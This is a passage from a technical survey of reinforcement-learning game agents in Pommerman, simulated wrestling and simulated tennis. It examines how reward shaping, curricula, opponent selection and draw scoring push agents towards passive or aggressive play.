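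The outside knowledge in this method is the game's rules for how long a bomb takes to explode, how far its flames reach and what stops them. The designer has to write these rules into the program, but the agent still has to work out where to lay a bomb and whom to attack.

### Skynet and the draws that remained

Skynet combined pruning with shaped reward and an opponent curriculum. Its filter removed moves into flames and into squares with no escape. It also barred the agent from placing a bomb close to its partner or while standing within reach of an earlier bomb. An opponent's death added 0.5 to the reward and a partner's death subtracted 0.5. Power-ups added 0.01 or 0.02, and moving to a square the agent had not visited recently added 0.001. A draw scored 0.

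Skynet first trained against motionless opponents and reached a win rate of about 70 per cent. Its next opponents picked at random from the actions that the filter classed as safe, but never laid bombs. Gao and colleagues chose them to avoid false positives, because an opponent that lays no bombs cannot kill itself, so every win has to come from the agent's own actions.

Against these evasive opponents, Skynet's win rate never reached 20 per cent. Almost all the other games were draws, so the agent learned from a final score of 0 more than four times out of five. Gao and colleagues give this as one reason learning was slow. Pruning had solved self-kills, but the agent again had few wins to learn from.

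Skynet could have spent whole drawn games trying to win rather than hiding, because an agent has to corner a player that dodges every bomb in order to kill it. A draw score of −1 would have widened the gap between drawing and winning, but it would not have helped the agent learn how to trap an opponent. Playing against an opponent that sometimes made the wrong move might have helped more.

Skynet trained for 955 iterations of 120 games each against the evasive opponents, then came second among the learning agents in a 2018 competition at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. In the competition, unlike in Skynet's training, the outer squares turned into rigid walls at set times and killed anyone standing on them. This rule makes it harder to wait for a draw but doesn't change the reward.

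Skynet's training used the rules of the game and the designers' judgement about which events to reward and which opponents an agent should face first. Gao and colleagues suggest that a designer could remove the filter once the agent has basic skills, so that any bias in the filter no longer affects the agent's strategy.

### A different set of actions

Peng, Pang and colleagues (2018) addressed the same problem differently in Navocado, the learning agent that finished ahead of Skynet. In *Continual Match Based Training in Pommerman*, they blame the local optimum partly on the six original actions, so they gave their agent 122: one for moving to each of the board's 121 squares and one for laying a bomb. A standard shortest-path program then found the way to the chosen square. An agent choosing uniformly at random from these actions lays a bomb in one choice out of 122, compared with one in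 six under the original rules.

The discount factor may have mattered as much. Navocado's discount factor started at 0.5 and was raised whenever learning levelled off. At 0.5, a death ten steps after the agent lays a bomb counts as only −0.001 when it lays the bomb, but as −0.5 one step before the explosion. The early penalty therefore fell almost entirely on failing to dodge rather than on laying the bomb. Peng and colleagues observed that agents with a low discount factor tended to learn quick reactions such as escaping an explosion, while a higher one favoured longer plans such as fetching a power-up.

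Navocado first learned to hide from explosions and to pick up power-ups already in the open. An extra reward for power-ups then led it to blow up wooden walls in search of more. The designers next paired it with another learning agent, and games became longer as both got better at escaping. When the designers finally allowed the agents to kick bombs, the agents attacked more, and the average game shortened from about 500 steps to 400.

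The order of these stages mattered. Agents that had not learned early to lay bombs beside wooden walls never learned it later, even after the designers restored the initial discount factor, though they could still learn advanced skills such as kicking. This fits the pattern in which agents explore less and less before they have mastered an attack, although Peng and colleagues compare it to a critical period in infancy.

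Peng and colleagues built knowledge of shortest paths into Navocado and trained it with staged rewards against hand-written opponents. They did not train a version with the original six actions for comparison, so their results cannot show how much the new action set contributed.

### A cautious teacher

An agent can also learn to handle bombs by copying a program that looks ahead. Monte Carlo tree search chooses a move by playing out many possible continuations in a simulator and favouring the moves that turn out best. Kartal and colleagues used it inside A3C. In one of the 24 parallel copies of the game, the search chose the moves, and the network learned to predict them while also learning from the reward. The training loss for that copy was

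L = L(A3C) − (1/N) Σ ln π(aᵢ),

where aᵢ is the move the search chose at step i, π(aᵢ) is the probability the network gave that move, and N is the length of the game. The other 23 copies trained as usual. After training, the network played without any search.

The search used as the teacher was not a strong player. Kartal and colleagues report in their later paper that, with 75 simulated continuations per move, it won 88 of 200 games against a motionless opponent. It could handle a bomb safely, killing itself in only 4 games, but it drew the other 108. Plain A3C did better than the search against the same opponent, and A3C with the teacher learned faster than plain A3C.

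Against the harder, rule-based opponent, the search alone averaged −0.23 and plain A3C averaged −0.27. Wins scored +1 and everything else scored −1, so these averages correspond to win rates of about 38 and 36 per cent. The network that learned from both the search and the reward did better than either. It may have done so because the reward already gave A3C an incentive to attack, and learning from the search taught it to survive its own bombs.

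In *Safer Deep RL with Shallow MCTS*, Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2019) doubled the number of continuations to 150 per move. The teacher became slightly stronger, but the network learned more slowly. They suggest that the slower search provided too few examples early in training. Three teachers produced better results than one, but six did no better than three.

This method needs a simulator that can play ahead from the current position, but no human knowledge of strategy. Kartal and colleagues tested it only on the small board with two players. Their 2018 paper also includes an aid that needs no outside knowledge. At step i of an N-step game, the network had to predict i/N, the fraction of the game completed. This gave it something to learn at every step instead of only at the end. The network learned faster and reached a better final policy against motionless and rule-based opponents.

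### Starting near the end

Backplay, the method proposed by Resnick and colleagues, first starts the agent a few steps before the end of a recorded game. As training goes on, the starting point moves back until the agent plays from the beginning. In the largest Pommerman experiment, which used recordings from 100 maps, training began within the last 32 steps of a game. The starting window moved back every 85 epochs, and from epoch 510 every game started at the beginning.

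Near the end of a game, many walls are gone and some opponents may already be dead. An agent that starts there may need to survive only one bomb to win. At x = 0.4, it survives one bomb 60 per cent of the time, but a series of eight only 1.7 per cent of the time. It therefore wins some games while it still handles bombs poorly. By the time the starting point has moved back to the walled corner, the agent has had a lot of practice.

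Resnick and colleagues analysed the gain in a simplified search for a goal M steps away, where α is the chance that a step brings the agent closer. If the starting point moves back m steps at a time, the training needed grows like

(M²/m) α⁻ᵐ

with Backplay, and at least like M α^(−M/2) without it. For M = 20, m = 1 and α = 0.2, leaving out constant factors, these come to 2,000 and about 195 million. The analysis assumes that only the distance to the goal matters, which is not true of a game with opponents, but it shows why many short problems can be far easier than one long one.

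In the free-for-all, with reward only for the final result, PPO agents that always started from the beginning of the game learned nothing of note. Agents that started from random points in the recorded games didn't either, so moving the starting point backwards gradually was important. The Backplay agents soundly beat three copies of the program that had supplied the recordings. On ten maps they had never seen, they won 416 games out of 1,000, with win rates of 18 to 85 per cent per map. They also learned to lay bombs and kick them at opponents, which the recorded program did not do.

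Backplay also worked when the agent took the place of the runner-up in the recorded game instead of the winner, though the results varied more between runs. Agents trained to imitate the same program directly were less successful. They won about 20 per cent of their games, no better than one copy of the program playing against three others.

Backplay takes its outside knowledge from a set of reasonably good games, using the positions but not the moves. It also needs a simulator that can start from any position. Learning suffered when the starting point moved back too quickly, but moving it too slowly only made training take longer.

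### Learning to bomb without a filter

By 2024, an agent could learn to use bombs on the full board with all six original actions and no pruning. In *Multi-Agent Training for Pommerman*, Huynh, Cao and Wu (2024) used PPO to train an agent for the team version with a curriculum and a shaped reward, followed by self-play. The curriculum's opponents stood still at first, then moved and dodged without laying bombs, and finally also laid bombs at random. The agent moved to the next stage each time its win rate reached 55 per cent.

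The shaped reward e gave 0.005 for every bomb the agent laid and 0.1 for every power-up. The game reward R gave +1 for each dead opponent and −1 for dying or drawing. The agent received a mixture of the two,

r = αe + (1 − α)R, with α = 1 − tanh(1.2x),

where x is the average number of opponents that died per game, from 0 to 2. When x is 0, α is 1, and the agent pays no penalty for killing itself. It loses only the bombs and power-ups it could have collected later. At x = 0.5, α is 0.46 and death costs 0.54. At x = 1, α falls to 0.17, and at x = 2 to 0.02.

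The penalty for dying therefore takes effect only as opponents begin to die, which usually means the agent has learned to use its bombs. This removes the early pressure against bombing. The bonus for each bomb does not have the potential-based form, so an agent could learn to lay bombs just to collect it. An agent limited to one bomb at a time could collect about 0.4 this way in a full game. This incentive shrinks with α, and the self-play stage used only the game reward.

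Linking α to performance also helped when the opponents became harder. In a comparison run, Huynh and colleagues lowered α on a fixed linear schedule. Like the main agent, that agent passed the first stage after about 5 million steps, but its performance collapsed against moving opponents, and it never got past them. In the main run, α rose again when the agent started to fail, so the agent resumed exploring with bombs. Huynh and colleagues note that a better linear schedule might also have worked, but a designer would have to find it by hand.

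After the curriculum, five copies of the agent trained for 200 million steps against one another and the three curriculum opponents. The system replaced any copy whose win rate fell below 45 per cent with one of the others. During this stage, the agents learned to trap opponents and kick bombs towards them.

The final agent won 98.85 per cent of its games against the game's baseline program, 96.23 per cent against Skynet and 88.33 per cent against Navocado. It did much worse against programs that search ahead or communicate with their teammates, winning between 1.75 and 30 per cent. These percentages may leave out draws. Huynh and colleagues describe 100 round-robin matches, but 100 games can't produce a win rate of 98.85 per cent, whereas 86 wins in 87 games rounds to that figure. If the missing games were draws, the agent still attacks well enough to win most games that have a winner against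 the first three opponents, but its win rates overstate how often it beats them.

Huynh and colleagues replaced the filter with other outside knowledge: a bonus for laying bombs, opponents that start out harmless, and a rule for when death should start to count.

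## Simulated wrestling: a training reward that is phased out

In Pommerman, Huynh and colleagues reduced the shaped reward as the agent got better at killing opponents. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI had earlier used a simpler rule in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), reducing the shaped reward to zero on a fixed schedule. They tried it on simulated bodies that had to learn to stand and move before they could compete.

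### Bodies, contests and scores

The experiments used two bodies in a physics simulator. The four-legged "ant" has eight powered joints, and the humanoid has 17. At every step, the agent's network outputs a command for each joint. Agents competed one against one in four contests.

| Contest | Aim | Win | Loss | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumo | Knock the opponent down or push it out of a round ring | +1,000 | −1,000 | Draw: −1,000 each |
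| Run to goal | Reach the goal behind the opponent first | +1,000 | −1,000 | Neither arrives: −1,000 each |
| You shall not pass | One agent runs for a goal, the other blocks it and stays standing | +1,000 | −1,000 | Blocker succeeds but has fallen: 0 for the blocker, −1,000 for the runner |
| Kick and defend | One agent shoots a ball at a goal, the other defends | +1,000 | −1,000 | A successful defender earns 500 more for touching the ball and 500 more for still standing |

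Bansal and colleagues trained the agents with PPO, collecting 409,600 steps of play from many parallel matches in each iteration. The algorithm evaluated each action using all the rewards from the rest of the match, whereas the first StarCraft II agents had counted only the next 40 steps. Bansal and colleagues used no entropy bonus. The agents explored through random variation in their joint commands, and training could reduce that variation.

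### What the draw score does to an agent that stands still

A sumo agent that stands still until time runs out gets −1,000, the same score as for being thrown out of the ring. With this score, holding for a draw is no longer a local optimum in the hold-or-attack model.

Discounting, which used a factor of 0.995, restores part of the incentive to stand still. If a match lasted 500 steps, a draw would count as −82 when valued from the start of the match, while a defeat at step 100 would count as −606. An attack decided at step 100 would then have to succeed about 43 per cent of the time to do as well as standing still.

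Early in training, an agent can also win just by staying upright, because its opponent falls over. Bansal and colleagues note that a humanoid with a random policy cannot stand and loses within a few steps. An agent could win similarly by hiding from Pommerman opponents that blew themselves up. But in sumo the opponents are learning too. Once both agents can stand, they will draw if they do nothing else, and each will get −1,000.

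### How the dense reward fades

Random movements almost never win these contests. A kicker, for example, has to reach the ball and send it past a defender before it earns anything for winning. Bansal and colleagues therefore gave the agents a dense reward, which is a shaped reward paid at every step. OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play*, a post about the same work, explains how they made the one for sumo. They took an existing reward for teaching a humanoid to walk, removed the part for forward speed and subtracted the distance from the centre of the ring:

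s = (standing bonus) − (distance from centre) − (costs of effort and impacts).

For the humanoid, the standing bonus is +5 when its body is high enough off the ground and −5 when it is not. For the ant, the corresponding values are +1 and −1. In run to goal, the dense reward instead includes forward speed and subtracts the distance to the goal.

At step t of a match that ends at step T with result R, the agent receives

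rₜ = αsₜ + (1 − α)R if t = T, and rₜ = αsₜ otherwise.

The coefficient α falls linearly to zero over the first 500 iterations, or the first 1,000 in kick and defend. If α starts at 1, both humanoids at first earn reward only for staying upright near the centre, so they move towards the same spot and collide. By iteration 250, α is 0.5, so standing earns 2.5 per step and the result is worth plus or minus 500. From iteration 500, the reward depends only on the result.

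Those 500 iterations contain about 205 million steps of play. In a typical run, the dense reward lasted for 10 to 15 per cent of training. It does not have the potential-based form that would preserve the best policies, so it can favour the wrong ones while it is in use. Once it is phased out, the agent trains on the original contest with the motor skills it has learned.

Agents trained this way did fight. Some humanoids took a stable stance and learned to knock opponents over with their heads. In another run, one agent learned to charge, and its opponent learned to step aside at the edge of the ring. The dense reward had no term for charging, head-butting or dodging.

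### Without the dense reward, and with it kept throughout

Bansal and colleagues call the dense reward crucial because, without it, the agents could not explore well enough to learn from match results. They give no win rate for agents trained without it and do not describe how those agents moved. The agents' failure to learn is evidence of poor exploration, but it does not show that they became passive.

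For the opposite comparison, Bansal and colleagues trained agents on the match result plus a dense reward kept at full strength. These agents played against agents whose dense reward faded, in sumo and in kick and defend, over 800 games at various points in training. The agents with the fading reward won "by a margin", but the paper shows the win rates as curves, without exact figures. The agents that kept the dense reward also needed more training.

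In sumo, the agents that kept the dense reward learned only to stand and move towards the centre. This is the study's only clear description of passive play, although Bansal and colleagues call it optimising part of the dense reward, not passivity. They do not say how often these agents drew, so it is unclear whether this limited their losses. In kick and defend, the defender learned to stay upright but not to defend. The kicker was not passive, but it carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it, and a defender trained with the fading reward could easily stop it.

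The size of the standing bonus helps to explain the sumo result. With a discount factor of 0.995, a humanoid that stood forever would collect 5/(1 − 0.995), or 1,000 points, as much as an immediate win. Suppose again that a match lasts 500 steps and an attack is decided at step 100, and ignore the smaller terms in the dense reward. The returns are then

- win at step 100: about 1,000,
- draw at step 500: about 837,
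- defeat at step 100: about −212.

With the training bonus, a humanoid's attacks have to succeed about 87 per cent of the time to earn as much as standing still, compared with 43 per cent when only the result counts. For the ant, whose bonus is a fifth as large, the figure is 52 per cent. A humanoid that won every match would still earn more than one that stood still, so by this estimate the passive agents were stuck on a worse policy. The bonus made the better policy much harder to reach, because attacks rarely succeed that often early in training.

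### Meeting older versions of the opponent

Bansal and colleagues found that the choice of opponent could also stop an agent from learning. When two ants in the run-to-goal game each trained against the other's latest version, one pulled ahead early and the other never recovered.

A learner that far behind has almost nothing to learn from. Suppose it wins one match in 10,000 and each match lasts 100 steps. An iteration then contains about 4,100 matches, and two iterations in three contain no win. Every match in those iterations scores −1,000, so the returns differ only through discounting, which favours stalling. The mismatch also harms the stronger agent. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained similar bodies whose shapes also changed, and observed in *CompetEvo* that the side with the advantage develops strategies that are not robust.

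To fix this, Bansal and colleagues saved old versions of each agent and picked one at random as the opponent for each match. A learner that has fallen behind can still beat some of these versions, so its returns vary again. The leading agent also has to keep beating styles of play that its opponent has since dropped.

To measure the effect, they trained sumo agents by self-play with four sampling rules. Each rule picks an opponent uniformly from versions δv to v, where v is the number of the latest version and δ differs between rules. With δ = 1, the agent always meets the latest version, and with δ = 0 it may meet any version since the start of training. The agents played one another at 30 points in training, and each win rate was calculated from 800 matches. The table gives each agent's average results against the other three, with draws calculated as the remainder after wins and losses.

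| Opponents in training | Humanoid: win / loss / draw (%) | Ant: win / loss / draw (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only (δ = 1) | 25 / 53 / 22 | 34 / 41 / 25 |
| Newest fifth (δ = 0.8) | 40 / 40 / 20 | 36 / 42 / 22 |
| Newest half (δ = 0.5) | 63 / 17 / 20 | 36 / 41 / 23 |
| All versions (δ = 0) | 35 / 54 / 11 | 50 / 32 / 18 |

For the humanoid, sampling opponents from the newest half of the saved versions worked far better than using only the latest version. Sampling from all versions lost most of that gain. For the ant, sampling from all versions worked best, and the other three rules for choosing opponents were almost equal. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the earliest humanoids are useless as opponents because they fall over at once, while even an ant that moves randomly is a reasonable opponent in a small ring.

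The humanoid trained against all versions drew least often but lost most often, so a low draw rate did not indicate good play. Each rule appears to have been tested with only one training run, so it is unclear how much of the difference was luck.

Old versions of one agent may all play similarly. OpenAI reports that agents learned to counter particular opponents and then failed against new ones. Bansal and colleagues therefore also trained three policies together, each playing against current and past versions of all three. The best humanoid trained this way did significantly better than the best of three trained separately. The ants gained little, perhaps because separate runs already produced similar ants.

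### Later tests of opponent selection

Random past opponents had no clear advantage in a later ant sumo experiment. Zhong, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization*, compared three rules: always play the latest version, the best past version or a random past version. They ran each rule four times. When the final agents met, each side scored between 49 and 51 per cent in every pairing. However, all the agents had started by imitating ants that could already wrestle, so the test is weak evidence about how beginners should choose opponents.

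In a simple football game on a grid, agents that started from scratch learned slowest when they trained against random past opponents. Counting draws as half a win, they scored only 38 per cent against agents trained on the latest version and 29 per cent against those trained on the best version. Zhong and colleagues blame the time spent on weak opponents. Their method trains several agents at once and gives each learner the hardest opponent in the group. With four pairs of agents, it scored 69 per cent in football against agents trained on the latest version, but only 51 per cent in sumo. A learner can still win against the hardest opponent in the group, because the agents all train together and are likely to be of similar strength.

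Training against the latest version also worked better in the card game Big 2. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), PPO agents that trained against their current policy won 43.5 per cent of games against the strongest fixed opponent. Those that trained against saved earlier versions, which provided more variety but less pressure to improve, won 40.6 per cent.

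*Alpha-Kitten* (2026), a study of another card game, uses a compromise based on AlphaStar's rule. The program chooses 70 per cent of opponents using that rule's x(1 − x) weighting, where x is the learner's average score against an opponent over the last 50 games. Under this weighting, an evenly matched opponent is about 13 times as likely to be chosen as one against which the learner scores 2 per cent. The other 30 per cent of choices are uniformly random, so the learner still sometimes meets opponents that are much too weak or too strong.

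The latest ant sumo agents, described in *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026), faced their newest saved version in 60 per cent of the groups of parallel training matches. The other groups used opponents drawn evenly from older versions. The final ant beat early versions most of the time. Against more recent versions it won less and drew more, though wins and draws together stayed above 50 per cent. Four people played it five times each and won two of the 20 games. These results show that this mix of opponents can produce a strong wrestler, but not that it works better than other mixes.

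Rho and colleagues take the rising number of draws as a sign that the opponents were getting stronger. Two passive agents would also draw, but this ant had learned to push. Its shaped reward was also less likely to encourage standing still. The ant earned 2 points for each metre it closed the distance to its opponent and 2 for each metre the opponent moved closer to the edge, and it lost points at the same rate when either distance grew. An ant that stands still against a motionless opponent earns nothing from either term.

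### A cheaper draw and a cautious wrestler

Several later versions of sumo score a draw above a loss. In *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments* (2017), a win scores +2,000, a loss −2,000 and a draw −1,000. Ignoring discounting and shaped reward, an attack has to succeed 25 per cent of the time to match a draw. Huang and colleagues use the same scores and say that without a penalty for draws, agents might not learn to be aggressive. The 2026 ants scored +20 for a win, −20 for a loss and −3 for a draw, which raises the required success rate to 42.5 per cent.

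In *Learning Diverse Risk Preferences in Population-based Self-play*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) deliberately trained a cautious ant in a game where a draw scored −1,000. They changed PPO to weight better-than-expected results by τ and worse-than-expected results by 1 − τ. An ordinary agent has τ = 0.5. The ant trained with τ = 0.3 spread its legs, lowered its body and gripped the floor to stay as still as possible, while the one trained with τ = 0.7 attacked constantly.

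A simple calculation shows how τ changes the value of an attack. Suppose a single step decides whether the attack wins or loses, with a probability p of winning. The attack is worth exactly as much as a draw when the weighted gain equals the weighted loss:

τp(2,000 + 1,000) = (1 − τ)(1 − p)(2,000 − 1,000).

For τ = 0.5, this gives p = 25 per cent, as before. For τ = 0.3 it gives 44 per cent, and for τ = 0.7 it gives 12.5 per cent. The cautious ant may have been right to avoid attacks that an ordinary agent should make, because its training objective gave extra weight to bad results.

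Such an ant can still be useful as a training opponent. Jiang and colleagues trained five agents together, starting with values of τ from 0.1 to 0.9, and replaced weak agents' settings with altered copies of strong agents' settings. The best agent won 67 per cent of its sumo matches against an agent trained by ordinary self-play, and 63 per cent against one from a group without varied attitudes to risk. The agent from the group without that variety won only 53 per cent of its matches against the self-play agent, so most of the gain seems to have come from mixing cautious and aggressive opponents. Jiang and colleagues tested only the best of three runs for each method.

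## Simulated tennis: defensive play that may be the right answer

The defensive tennis agent in *Learning Tennis Strategy Through Curriculum-Based Dueling Double Deep Q-Networks* won almost all its matches, so it had not settled for limiting its losses. Its designer, Vishnu Mohan, attributes its caution mainly to the penalty for losing points. The paper gives the simulator's probabilities and reward function in enough detail to test this explanation.

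### A simulator with ten shots

In Mohan's simulator, the agent chooses a type of shot from three options when serving, three when returning serve and four during a rally. The simulator then determines at random whether that shot wins the point, loses it or keeps it going, without modeling the flight of the ball.

| Shot | Wins the point | Loses the point | Play continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat serve, wide | 42% | 13% | 45% |
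| Flat serve, down the centre | 40% | 12% | 48% |
| Kick serve at the body | 28% | 8% | 64% |
| Aggressive return | 20% | 18% | 62% |
| Neutral return | 14% | 10% | 76% |
| Blocked return | 9% | 6% | 85% |
| Aggressive groundstroke | 16% | 15% | 69% |
| Neutral rally shot | 9% | 7% | 84% |
| Approach to the net | 14% | 13% | 73% |
| Defensive lob | 6% | 5% | 89% |

The simulator adjusts these base probabilities for tiredness, close scores, long rallies and the opponent's skill. The opponent never chooses a shot. Its skill θ only changes the agent's chances, multiplying the probability of a winning shot by 1 − 0.5(θ − 0.5), so a skill of 0.50 leaves the base probabilities unchanged.

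The agent was a deep Q-network with two common modifications. A "dueling" network estimates the value of the situation, V(s), separately from the advantage of each action, A(s, a), and combines them as

Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − (average of A over all ten actions).

Double Q-learning uses one copy of the network to pick the best next action and an older copy to estimate that action's value, which reduces overestimation. Training lasted 1,500 best-of-three matches and took about 70 minutes on an ordinary processor. The opponent's skill rose from 0.40 to 0.44, 0.47 and finally 0.50, while epsilon fell from 1 to 0.023.

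The trained agent won all 50 of its test matches at each skill level from 0.35 to 0.50, and 49 of 50 at 0.55. In a test of 500 matches at 0.50, it won 98.2 per cent. It blocked about 94 per cent of serves. In rallies it played defensive lobs 60 to 64 per cent of the time and aggressive groundstrokes about 30 per cent, and it almost never approached the net. Mohan estimates that lobs make up only 5 to 15 per cent of professionals' rally shots.

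### What a 98 per cent win rate is worth

The table of shots favours the agent. A player who chose every shot at random would win about 53 per cent of rallies, 64 per cent of points on its own serve and 54 per cent on the opponent's. At a skill of 0.50, the trained agent won 65.0 per cent of points on its own serve and 52.6 per cent on the opponent's. Training changed how the agent played but had little effect on how often it won points.

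Tennis scoring amplifies this modest advantage. Under the rules for games, sets and tie-breaks, a player with the random player's percentages would win about 99 per cent of best-of-three matches. This estimate ignores the simulator's adjustments, which are small at this skill level.

The advantage comes mainly from the opponent's weak serve. Servers won 64.2 per cent of points at the Australian Open from 2017 to 2019, according to *A Markov process approach to untangling intention versus execution in tennis* (Chan, Fearing and colleagues, 2021). Against an equal opponent, the agent would therefore win about 36 per cent of points when returning, rather than 54.

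The failures Mohan reports are hard to reconcile with this table. A plain deep Q-network won only 1 match in 100 at a skill of 0.50, and three-quarters of its shots were lobs. According to the table, its mix of shots should have won 66 per cent of points on serve and 55 per cent on return, and so nearly every match. Agents trained without the curriculum reached a win rate of only 15 per cent, although the curriculum's start at 0.40 instead of 0.50 raises the chance of a winning shot by just a twentieth. Mohan rewrote the simulator during the project, so these runs may have used other probabilities. They are weak evidence that the dueling network or the curriculum was necessary.

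### Why the penalty for losing does not explain the lobs

The first of several reasons Mohan gives for the defensive style conflicts with the paper's own reward function. Mohan says a lost point brings a large penalty and a won point only a modest reward, but the reward for winning a point is always at least as large as the penalty for losing one. A lost point scores −1, or −0.8 if the agent lost it with an aggressive shot. A won point scores +1 plus any bonuses: 0.4 for an aggressive winner, 0.4 for a rally of more than six shots, 0.7 for a game or break point, 0.8 for breaking serve and 0.3 for holding it.

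Even a heavier penalty would not by itself make caution pay, because a tennis point cannot end in a draw. If P is the probability of winning the point and c the penalty for losing it, the expected reward is

P − (1 − P)c = (1 + c)P − c.

This rises with P for any value of c, so the best shot is always the one that wins the most points. The loss penalty mattered in the hold-or-attack model because the agent could choose a draw instead.

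The agent's serving is further evidence against a general tendency to avoid losing. About 90 per cent of its serves were flat and wide, the serve with the highest chance of losing the point outright. The table shows that this serve is worse than the other two at keeping points going and reducing early errors, although Mohan suggests that it does both.

The penalty may have mattered in an earlier version, where a lost point scored −5. With the final table's probabilities, even an agent that won 56 per cent of its points would average about −1.6 per point, so it could do better by playing fewer points before the match's 750-shot limit. Mohan reports that agents learned "endless defensive loops" at one stage, and that an early agent blocked 87 per cent of serves. But after Mohan reduced the penalty to −1, the final agent blocked an even higher share of serves.

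### Being paid to keep the ball in play

Rallies of 8 to 15 shots gave the agent little information about which shots had helped, so Mohan added a reward of 0.05 for every shot that kept the rally going. This reward explains the lobs better than the penalty does.

Suppose the agent repeats one rally shot until the point ends. If the shot wins with probability w, loses with probability l and continues with probability k = 1 − w − l, the agent wins the point with probability w/(w + l). With +1 for winning, −1 for losing and b for each continuation, its expected reward is

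(w − l + bk)/(w + l).

The paper does not give these results, but they follow from its probabilities and rewards:

| Shot repeated | Points won | Average shots | Reward, win or loss only | With 0.05 per continuation | With aggressive-shot bonuses too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive groundstroke | 52% | 3.2 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| Approach to the net | 52% | 3.7 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Neutral rally shot | 56% | 6.3 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
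| Defensive lob | 55% | 9.1 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The neutral shot and the lob both win more points than the aggressive groundstroke, so some caution is correct in this simulator whatever the designer rewards. The neutral shot is best if only the result of the point counts. The per-shot reward makes the lob best, because a rally of lobs earns it about eight times on average. Any per-shot reward above 0.012 puts the lob ahead of the neutral shot.

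The aggressive-shot bonuses nearly cancel this effect. An agent that otherwise always lobs loses only about 0.015 in expected reward by playing one aggressive groundstroke instead. Because the two shots are so close in expected reward, small changes in tiredness or score could change which is better. This may be why the agent still attacked on about 30 per cent of its rally shots.

These figures leave out tiredness, pressure, discounting and the bonuses for important points. They also leave out the bonus for winning long rallies, which would add about 0.11 for the lob, 0.08 for the neutral shot and 0.02 for the aggressive one. Elsewhere, Mohan mentions a small penalty per step and another for unfinished matches, but doesn't give their sizes. If the final agent's reward also included a step penalty, the lob's lead would be smaller or would disappear.

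Survival bonuses have a similar effect in other tasks. The standing bonus in simulated wrestling made it harder for humanoids to learn to attack. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) tested giving a simulated walker a bonus of 0, 1 or 5 for each step it stayed upright. With no bonus it tended to fall forward, with a bonus of 5 it stood still, and with a bonus of 1 it learned to walk best. A survival bonus can therefore help an agent early in training, but the designer has to keep it small enough that the agent still gains from doing the task.

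When two learning agents play each other, a reward for each returned shot could also encourage them to cooperate. At 0.05 per shot, 40 extra returns would give each agent as much reward as the difference between winning and losing the point. Both could gain by keeping the rally going, so the game would no longer be zero-sum.

### Was the agent stuck?

Discounting complicates the case for the lob. The agent's episode was a whole match, not a single point, and its discount factor was 0.99 per shot. It earned an average of 81.6 over 537 shots, or about 0.15 per shot, so in the middle of a match its future rewards were worth roughly

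0.15/(1 − 0.99) = 15.

A rally of lobs lasts about six shots longer than one of aggressive groundstrokes, which delays the rest of the match. This delay reduces discounted reward by about 0.8, far more than the 0.05 that the lob gains within the point. By this calculation, an agent that maximised its discounted return would attack for most of the match and prefer the lob only near the end.

The network may have failed to learn this because the advantage is hard to detect. Choosing an aggressive shot over a lob once adds between 0.1 and 0.25 to an estimate of about 15, while the result of each point changes the reward by about 2. The agent could therefore have been stuck in defensive play that earned slightly less discounted reward than attacking.

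For winning points, however, the agent was right to avoid frequent attacks, and the reward within each point favoured the lob. The case most resembles one where the reward favours caution, but because the agent was trained to maximise discounted return, it may also have failed to learn a better strategy. A tester could check this by playing many full matches with each rally shot fixed in turn and comparing the discounted returns. If the aggressive groundstroke earned the most, the agent was stuck on a worse strategy for its objective, even though attacking would have won fewer points.

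*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) reports a much clearer case of agents getting stuck. The agents had to follow a path and lost a little reward for each step off it. A perfect agent never steps off the path, so the penalty left the best policy unchanged. Yet every type of network ended with a success rate of zero, because the agents stayed on squares they had learned were safe until time ran out. Two methods that reward exploration raised the success rate to 55–60 per cent for two of the networks. The tennis agent could not wait safely, because even a lob loses the point 5 per cent of the time.

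### Caution in real tennis

Mohan treats the agent's differences from professionals as a sign of unrealistic play, but professionals' habits are not necessarily the best strategy. Chan and colleagues built a model of tennis from simulated shots based on Australian Open data, with a setting for how far shots land from where the player aims. They compared a typical player with one who aimed 50 per cent more shots at the middle of the court and one who aimed 50 per cent more at the sidelines, the corners and other riskier targets.

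The riskier style won more points only for very accurate players. Its advantage disappeared when the error setting reached about 4, on a scale where 1 means near-perfect accuracy and 13 matches the average player in the data. A player of average accuracy did better with the conservative style. Chan and colleagues give a reward only for winning points, so their result does not depend on rewarding long rallies. The result supports aiming at safer targets, but not hitting mostly lobs.

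People can also misjudge how much risk to take. In *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve*, Sandholtz, Hanson and colleagues (2026) asked eight university players to mark their best targets for serves, then measured where 567 serves landed. They calculated the best target for each player's accuracy, separately for first and second serves and for four areas of the court. In 57 of the 64 combinations, the player marked a target closer to the edge of the service box, and so riskier, than the centre of their actual serves. In 44, the centre of the actual serves was also closer to the edge than the calculated best target, so the players usually took more risk than was optimal under the model.

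### Getting the agent to attack

Small changes to the reward would make the aggressive groundstroke the best rally shot in Mohan's simulator. The next table uses the same calculation as before, without discounting or the other bonuses.

| Change | Best rally shot | Rally points won |
|---|---|---|
| None | Lob | 55% |
| Remove the payment, keep the aggressive-shot bonuses | Aggressive | 52% |
| Keep the payment, raise the bonus for aggressive winners from 0.4 to 0.5 | Aggressive | 52% |
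| Remove the bonuses, charge 0.04 per continuation | Aggressive | 52% |
| Remove both the payment and the bonuses | Neutral | 56% |
| Let aggressive groundstrokes win 20% of the time instead of 16% | Aggressive | 57% |

The first three changes make the agent attack by rewarding attacking play, but it wins fewer points. With the original shot probabilities, the agent wins the most points when it is rewarded only for the result, but this leads to neutral rallies. The aggressive groundstroke becomes the best way to win only when the simulator makes it more effective. If 15 per cent of these shots still lost the point, more than 19.3 per cent would have to win it.

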